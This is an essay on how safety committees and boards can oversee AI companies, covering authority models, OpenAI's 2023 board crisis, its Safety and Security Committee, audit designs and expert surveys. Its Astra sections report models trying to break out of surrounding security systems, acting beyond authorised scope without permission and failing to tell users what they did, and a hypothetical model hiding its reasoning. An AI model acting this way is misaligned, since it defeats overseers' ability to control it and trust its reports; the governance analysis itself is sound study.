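A committee that can stop a release may still approve whatever managers propose, because it doesn't know enough to disagree. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little will usually "rubber-stamp" a subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could legally overrule him.

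### What the right to decide is worth

The paper's examples of a superior and a subordinate include a board of directors and its managers. To apply the paper's model to an AI company, suppose an overseer and a manager must choose one of several plans for a new AI system. The plans look alike until somebody investigates, and each person learns either everything about them or nothing.

- **E** is the chance that the overseer is informed.
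- **e** is the chance that the manager is informed.
- **B** is what the overseer gains from the plan she likes best.
- **a** is the chance that the manager's favourite plan also suits the overseer. If it doesn't, she gains nothing, so she can expect a × B when he gets his way.

| Who is informed | Chance | Her gain if she has the right to decide | Her gain if he has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | E × e | B | a × B |
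| Only the overseer | E × (1 − e) | B | B |
| Only the manager | (1 − E) × e | a × B | a × B |
| Neither | (1 − E) × (1 − e) | 0 | 0 |

When only the overseer or only the manager is informed, the other accepts the informed person's suggestion because they have nothing better to propose. The right to decide therefore matters only when both are informed, in which case it gets the overseer B instead of a × B.

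The paper's payoffs give the same result. With the right, the overseer expects EB + (1 − E)eaB, minus the cost of her own investigation. Without it, if both people's effort stays fixed, she expects eaB + (1 − e)EB, minus the same cost. The right is therefore worth E × e × (1 − a) × B to her.

Suppose the manager is informed 90% of the time and his favourite plan suits the overseer 60% of the time. If the overseer is informed 10% of the time, the right to decide is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × B, or 0.036B. If she is informed half the time, it is worth 0.18B, five times as much.

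Information is also worth more to an overseer who can decide. In this example, becoming informed half the time instead of a tenth of the time gains her 0.184B if she has the right to decide and only 0.04B if she doesn't. Axon's ethics board had studied armed police drones for more than a year when the company bypassed it.

### Where the model fits AI oversight badly

The formula holds the manager's effort fixed, but Aghion and Tirole argue that a manager who expects to be overruled will investigate less. In one example, the overseer is informed 10% of the time, and her right to decide reduces the manager's chance of being informed from 90% to 80%. Her expected benefit is then 0.532B if she keeps the right and 0.55B if she gives it to him, so she would do better to let him decide.

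That argument is strongest when nobody knows the right answer yet, as when engineers look for a safe way to run a new kind of agent. The paper contrasts this with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Skipping a required safety test is more like embezzlement. A committee probably risks little by being strict about required tests and more by second-guessing every research decision.

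The model also assumes that an uninformed overseer would rather approve the manager's plan than have no plan. This is often wrong for safety, since releasing a dangerous AI model can be much worse than releasing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole change the assumption so that one plan would cause the overseer a loss. She can then refuse to approve anything until the manager shows her evidence that rules out the harmful plan. The formula may therefore understate the value of a safety committee's veto, as long as the committee can check the evidence it receives.

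However, a veto can also give managers a reason to withhold information. In the model, a manager whom the overseer can overrule wants her to be better informed only if the chance that her preferred plan suits him is greater than e. If e is 0.9, her preferred plan would have to suit him more than 90% of the time. A manager who makes the final decision himself does not have this reason to withhold information. This supports the case for advisory panels, although a committee can discourage managers from withholding evidence by refusing to approve a release without it.

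Finally, the subordinate in the basic model never needs to quit, because the superior's decisions never leave him worse off than doing nothing would. In a real company, a decision can leave managers and employees much worse off, and they can quit.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its own staff

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do so, and the law firm WilmerHale later found that they acted within their broad discretion. Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government.

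Nobody outside OpenAI's board could outvote the directors. Investors had stakes in a business that the nonprofit controlled, and Microsoft had no board seat despite committing about $13 billion. But investors lobbied for Altman's return over the weekend, and his dismissal put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman.

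The threat was credible because the letter's signatories said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, and Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use much of its technology. The staff could have continued similar work there, leaving the directors in control of a company with almost no employees. Under the deal that brought Altman back, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed and now sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

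Poor information better explains why the directors distrusted Altman than why they lost. By their account, managers had misled them about safety approvals. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, testified that they lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", Courthouse News reports. They knew enough to make a decision, but in their public statement they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples, so employees had little reason to take their side.

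The directors had also prepared badly. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review says they acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders, and did not expect to destabilise the company. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days. If they had had a committed successor and a detailed explanation ready, they might have kept the support of more staff through the first weekend.

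The third explanation is that the people and money OpenAI depended on could go elsewhere. This probably mattered most, because even a well-prepared board would have faced Microsoft's offer and employees worried about their shares. Employees who signed the letter didn't necessarily trust Altman. Rosie Campbell, who later left OpenAI over safety concerns, testified that she had signed only because she feared what would happen without him, according to Sarkari Forms. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, even an employee who agreed with the directors might have wanted Altman back.

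The explanations overlap, since better preparation might have stopped the rush to leave before it grew. With only one case, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

The episode should worry an overseer whose main power is to replace a company's leaders, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is less discouraging for a committee that can delay a model, because employees are unlikely to resign over a month's delay and managers can carry out the decision without a new chief executive. But a committee that blocked the company's best model for a year could threaten the value of employees' shares and might then face the same kind of revolt.

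### Two formal requests for delay

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee's requests for more data had held up other models, and he reported no pushback. Six months earlier, he had declined to discuss this with O'Brien because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

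The requests for data fit the footnote in Aghion and Tirole's paper well. The committee could delay a launch without knowing that the model was dangerous, by declining to finish its review until managers gave it better evidence. This may be how the committee has its greatest influence, especially as it had only four members, all part-time, when Kolter testified, while around 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026).

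Lopatto and Field reported that the committee had "formally delayed" models, but Kolter used the word "requested". If managers could have refused, the two formal cases show that they listened to the committee, but not that it can overrule them.

The public doesn't know which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. A two-day delay to finish paperwork would count the same as a two-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. The committee gained the power to delay releases about 20 months before Kolter testified, but OpenAI hasn't said how many releases the committee reviewed in that time. The delays may predate the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. Kolter told O'Brien that those agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

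The lack of pushback is ambiguous too. Managers may have accepted delays they disliked because they respected the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that managers didn't mind. In the second case, a would be close to 1 and the veto would add little.

Kolter is a director of the nonprofit that Musk was suing, so he had some reason to present its oversight as effective, though he was testifying under oath. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But Musk had sued over the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict is little evidence about the committee.

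### Who cleared GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI's public statements attribute the decisions on Astra to the company and don't mention the SSC. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that "we" had concluded the night before that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

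On 1 September OpenAI wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The safety overview published with the launch two days later was also written in the company's name.

A cautious overseer could reasonably have cleared Astra or asked for another month of work. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

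On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical account of the model's safety. The new version explained more fully how the alignment tests related to the model's training, and warned that not observing failures did not establish that Astra was reliable across settings. If the SSC reviewed the release, it needed to understand those limits before the launch on 3 September.

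Management probably decided to release Astra, and the SSC probably reviewed that decision, since OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on major releases. There is no public evidence that the committee formally approved the model, asked for changes or considered a delay. If the committee's contractual approval right covers individual releases, management should have needed its agreement.

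The August slowdown can't be credited to the committee either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes an industry under pressure after a string of cyber incidents, with worried researchers at several companies. OpenAI's managers had plenty of reasons to be careful even if the SSC had said nothing.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the employee who heads OpenAI's safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's shortcomings in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

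GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less prone to what the company calls laziness. But it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it runs into obstacles.

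The reporting presents this as the company's own decision, and again nobody mentions the SSC, so management seems to have stopped the model on its own initiative. The committee might have objected privately first, but there is no evidence of that.

Shelving the model had a commercial cost. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and the announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. The decision is still an imperfect test of whether OpenAI puts safety before profit, because an agent that misreports its work is also a worse product. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would shelve a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

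### Why an unused veto proves little

Managers who expect a committee to reject a model with weak monitoring may strengthen the monitoring before they submit the model. The committee's veto power has then made the model safer, even though the committee never used it. A committee that approves everything would also have no vetoes to report, so a lack of vetoes doesn't show whether the power has any effect.

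Counting vetoes is a poor way to tell an alert oversight committee from a passive one. Suppose managers anticipate the alert committee's objections so well that it blocks only 2% of releases, while the passive committee blocks none. The alert committee would still have about a 67% chance of approving 20 releases in a row (0.98²⁰), so that record would be only about 1.5 times as likely under the passive committee.

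Managers will anticipate a veto only if they believe the committee might use it. The SSC's two formal requests may have helped convince them that it might, even if both delays were short. The requests are also decent evidence that the committee isn't completely passive, but they don't show that it would stop a model that managers badly wanted to release.

Comparing decisions the veto covers with decisions it doesn't would help show whether it has an effect. If managers are much more careful about releases, which the SSC can halt, than about internal tests, which it may not control, the veto might be part of the reason. OpenAI says that, based on later testing, the safeguards it used for public products in July 2026 would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The evaluation involved had weaker safeguards than those products, which fits this explanation. But customers and the risk of lawsuits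 also give OpenAI reasons to be careful about releases, and testers sometimes have to switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do.

Internal records would give a clearer answer:

| Record | If managers anticipate the veto | If the committee is passive |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the release plan | Managers add tests or safeguards because they expect the committee to ask for them | Managers plan the launch without considering the committee's views |
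| The committee's questions and the replies | Members ask specific questions and follow up weak answers | Members ask little, or accept vague answers |
| Dates of papers, meetings and launches | Papers arrive early, and managers leave time for changes | Papers arrive just before a launch date that nobody expects to move |
| Disputes among the company's testers | Managers resolve them before the review or present both sides | Members approve the model without asking whether anyone disagreed |

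The drafts matter most, because they could show what managers would have done without the committee. Suppose an early plan had no outside testing, and a manager added some with the note "the SSC will want this". That would be good evidence that the veto changed the plan, even if the committee later approved the model in ten minutes. If managers had planned the same tests before anyone thought about the committee, the veto probably made no difference.

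The disclosures that Not For Private Gain wants from OpenAI would cover the SSC's formal delays but could leave out these less visible effects. An investigator would also need records of models that managers withdrew before review. For example, if the SSC's likely objections had contributed to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, that model might not appear on a list of those the committee had formally considered.

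Managers who know outsiders will read the records may write them for that audience. They can easily add a note afterwards praising the committee's influence, but it is harder to fake the date the committee received the test results, or a launch date that moved after it asked a question.

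## Which designs do governance researchers propose?

Governance researchers have proposed ethics boards that advise or overrule managers, internal audit teams that check managers' work on the directors' behalf, and a division of duties known as the three lines of defence. A company could combine these designs, since a committee that can halt a release still needs somebody to tell it whether the test results are reliable.

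### Five choices for an ethics board

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as a group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Their examples range from Meta's Oversight Board to an internal committee at Microsoft. They write that there is "no one-size-fits-all" design, so they recommend one option for some design choices and only list the options for others.

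| Choice | Main options | What the authors favour |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret ethical principles, hear whistleblowers | No fixed list, though they think an extra check on releases is desirable |
| Legal structure | A separate organisation under contract, or a group of employees | No clear choice |
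| Membership | The company or a special committee picks the first members, and the company or the board picks later ones | Often a special committee for the first members, and removal only for a serious reason, never for a decision |
| Decisions | Various majorities and quorums, with binding or non-binding results | No voting rule, but they think binding decisions are probably more effective |
| Resources | Money from the company or donors, and information from managers or the board's own inquiries | Indirect funding, such as a trust, and several sources of information |

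Some of these responsibilities could backfire. If an ethics board helps assess risks, other teams may rely on it and test less thoroughly. That would be dangerous if the board had time only for a quick check. The authors find the whistleblowing role promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

Some governance researchers see a trade-off between independence and knowledge in a board's legal structure. A separate organisation can bind the company by contract and build expertise by serving several companies, but it takes longer to learn how each one works. A board of employees can learn more from colleagues, but managers can disband it or punish its members for unwelcome advice. A separate board could send a member to research meetings to learn some of what employees know.

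If a company ignores the board despite a binding contract, the worst legal consequence is usually that it owes money, which it might willingly pay to release a very profitable model. The two proposed structures leave out committees of directors, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

Some governance researchers warn that requiring too large a majority can bias an ethics board towards inaction. Inaction is cautious if a release needs the board's approval, but not if the board can only veto it. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to act, but one seat is empty and one member has a conflict of interest. The other three must all agree, so one member who disagrees with the other two can block a release under an approval right or let it through under a veto.

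The authors think most of an ethics board's value depends on its members' ability and willingness to do the job. Members also need enough time. Axon's ethics board officially met only twice a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Two meetings a year might be enough to discuss a new stun gun, but not to review several AI models whose test results run to hundreds of pages.

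### Three lines of defence

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts a model that became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

1. **The first line** builds the products and manages their risks. At an AI company it includes research leads and product managers, who answer to executives such as the chief technology officer.
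2. **The second line** consists of risk and compliance specialists who help the first line and challenge its work. The chief risk officer reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.
3. **The third line** is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs properly. It reports directly to the board of directors.

For example, a research lead might report that a model refuses 99% of requests to help with cyberattacks. A second-line specialist could object that the testers wrote all the requests in English. An internal auditor would ask why the company had no rule about testing other languages, and could warn the directors that earlier results had the same gap.

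*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third line, internal audit. The chief risk officer tells the directors how serious the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, and receive whistleblowers' reports.

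Schuett also warns that audits slow things down, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He writes that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed about OpenAI's 2023 board crisis.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out practical details that Schuett left open. They consider audits of the models, the security and monitoring systems around them, and the company's decision-making. An audit of decision-making would cover the company's safety committees, its rules for approving releases, and any cases where someone overrode those rules. An auditor could therefore check whether managers were bypassing the oversight body.

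Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings about a model to go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. They expect findings about who may approve a release to last longer. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year could release three between audits.

Some governance researchers see advantages in combining a permanent head of audit inside the company with outside specialists who join for particular jobs. The permanent head could see secrets that the company wouldn't show every contractor. The specialists would bring skills the company lacks and make the findings more credible.

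The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to make somebody responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and to send the results to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets companies decide who does the work, so signing it doesn't commit them to an internal audit team.

### Workers, investors and governments

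An oversight body may also need support from others inside and outside the company. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys how managers, workers and investors inside a company, and various groups outside it, can improve its conduct. In a summary for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Schuett counts nine types of actor and concludes that they often achieve the most by working together.

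Workers have influence because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. If a company ignored its safety committee, researchers who credibly threatened to leave could make managers reconsider. But workers can also use this power against overseers, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

Investors can support a committee by voting against directors who ignore it, or by asking for the committee's reports before they invest more. Investors have less influence where founders control most of the votes. Governments can turn a company's promises into legal duties, as California has done with published safety frameworks.

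Each group also has its own interests. Investors may want more safety after an accident and faster releases after a competitor's launch. An oversight body that relies on investors' support could lose it when a delay becomes expensive.

### What 51 experts thought in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. They invited 92 people in April and May 2023, and 51 (55.4%) replied. The paper's comparison of sectors includes 25 respondents from AI companies, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society.

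| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 98.0% | 51 |
| Outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 |
| An internal audit team | 86.3% | 51 |
| A risk committee of the board | 81.1% | 37 |
| A chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |
| Treating internal use of models much like public release | 77.8% | 36 |

Only two of the 37 people who answered the question on board risk committees opposed them, while four said they didn't know. On average, respondents from AI companies supported the 50 practices more strongly than the others did. But they were less supportive of pausing training when a model shows dangerous capabilities, scoring 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, though this difference was not statistically significant.

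The results are good evidence that these ideas had support among specialists, but not that they work. The authors chose the experts themselves and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew of. The statements were also abstract, so they were easy to agree with. For example, an expert could support a risk committee without deciding whether it should be able to stop a release, the question companies are most likely to dispute.

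### One release, step by step

In a hypothetical design that combines several of these ideas, a company's five-member safety committee must approve a new model before staff first use it and again before its release.

| Step | Rule | Known failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The chief risk officer tells the committee before staff first use a model, and again 30 working days before a planned release | An OpenAI director learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter |
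| Evidence | The committee sees all test results, incident records and outside evaluators' full reports, and internal audit lists anything missing | OpenAI's staff noticed several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack but didn't connect them |
| Time | The committee has 15 working days, which start when internal audit confirms that the evidence is complete | Axon told its ethics board about the school drones shortly before announcing them |
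| Vote | Approval takes three votes even if members are absent, and no executive has a vote | Sam Altman sat on OpenAI's original safety committee |
| Disagreement | Managers can revise the plan, or appeal to the full board, where two-thirds of the non-executive directors must vote to overrule the committee | OpenAI's senior leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group |
| Publication | Within ten working days of the final decision, the committee publishes the vote, any conditions and any override, without technical secrets | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without disclosing whether the SSC had approved it |

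Suppose managers want to release a new coding model in six weeks. The auditors find that the monitoring software was off during one important test, and staff take a week to repeat it. The committee's 15 days begin only after the test has been repeated.

The outside evaluators warn in their report that the model sometimes hides its reasoning. One committee member owns shares in a major supplier and steps aside. The other four split two to two, so the model doesn't get the three votes it needs. The committee tells managers that it wants better monitoring first.

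Four of the six weeks have passed, and the managers believe a competitor is about to launch a similar model. They can improve the monitoring and try again, or appeal. If the company has nine non-executive directors, six must vote to overrule the safety committee, or the model has to wait. If six do, the company can release the model on time but must publish the fact that its directors overruled the committee.

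Schuett and colleagues mention a looser option, under which the directors could overrule an ethics board if they reached the same voting majority as the ethics board had. For example, 60% of the directors could reverse a three-to-two refusal. This wouldn't protect the ethics board much if most directors usually sided with the chief executive.

The design could delay a release by fifteen working days, or three weeks, which is about a fifth of the 110 days between major releases. The committee could save time by reading early results while staff finish testing. It would also need a faster procedure for urgent updates, since a three-week wait to fix a security flaw could do more harm than good.

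The design also depends heavily on internal audit, so the safety committee, not the chief executive, should appoint and dismiss the head of audit. The committee's powers should be in the company's charter, because if the board could repeal them by a simple majority, it could overrule the committee without winning the appeal.

### How much evidence supports these designs?

Many companies use the three lines of defence model, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that he cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model. Scandals and crises have happened despite it, which might mean that the model failed or that companies applied it badly.

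The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did. But managers may feel safer after an audit even if the risk has not fallen. Other studies link internal audit to better prevention and detection of fraud. Auditors generally know what fraud looks like, but there may be no reliable test for whether an AI model is concealing its abilities.

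The ethics board paper relies mainly on reasoning and a few examples, including Google's failed council. Gomez and colleagues rate the cost and disruption of different kinds of audit as low, medium or high, but the ratings appear to be their own judgments rather than measurements at AI companies. No study seems to compare the safety records of AI companies with and without these structures, and it would be hard to do one well with so few leading companies.

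This lack of evidence isn't a good reason to reject rules that are easy to follow. Telling a committee about a model before staff use it takes almost no effort, and in some cases directors have learned too late. A full three-line structure with dozens of new employees needs a stronger justification, especially at a small company where people might spend more time reporting on safety than working on it.

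### Can companies oversee themselves?

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that AI companies should create stronger oversight bodies without waiting for legislation. They think laws are necessary but too slow to be enough on their own, because companies have moved on to new technology by the time legislators respond. They set requirements for these bodies, while the earlier ethics board paper mostly listed options. They say the body should make binding decisions, receive public replies to its other recommendations, control its own membership, and have funding that the company can't take back. It should also publish its decisions and apply standards that the company can't change for convenience.

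Both authors are members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they have useful experience but also an interest in promoting their own institution. Their model may not transfer easily, since Meta can restore a deleted post but an AI company can't recall weights that people have copied. They suggest international human rights law as one possible outside standard. It covers free speech in detail but helps much less in deciding what chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is acceptable.

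Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, is more sceptical of relying on companies. In WBOI's September 2026 interview, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she said that all the leading companies claim to want to do things the right way, but questioned whether the public could trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck". She added that the companies are improvising because there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely.

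In November, an interviewer asked Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, whether Altman was trustworthy. She replied that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She wants different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said companies should disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see, and should let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

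Toner objects to arrangements that work only if the right people are in charge, but her position doesn't rule out strong company committees. She served on a board that could dismiss its chief executive, and said in November that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again. Her objection and the view of Schuett and colleagues that an ethics board's value depends mostly on its members can both be true. Good members make better use of their powers, and firm rules limit the damage when members are weak or the chief executive misleads them.

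Paul Christiano chose to work from inside by joining the SSC, but he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Schuett likewise doesn't want to rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily, and expects regulation to be needed eventually.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how much to expect from company bodies before stronger laws exist than about the final goal. Supporters can point out that a committee inside a company can see secret evidence and act within days. Critics can reply that the people who lose money from a delay often have the power to weaken the committee, and that a respected committee may make legislators feel less need to act.

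A law could require companies to have a safety committee, internal auditors and access for outsiders, but leave decisions on individual models to the committee. The committee would then be harder to abolish, and legislators would not have to judge every test result.
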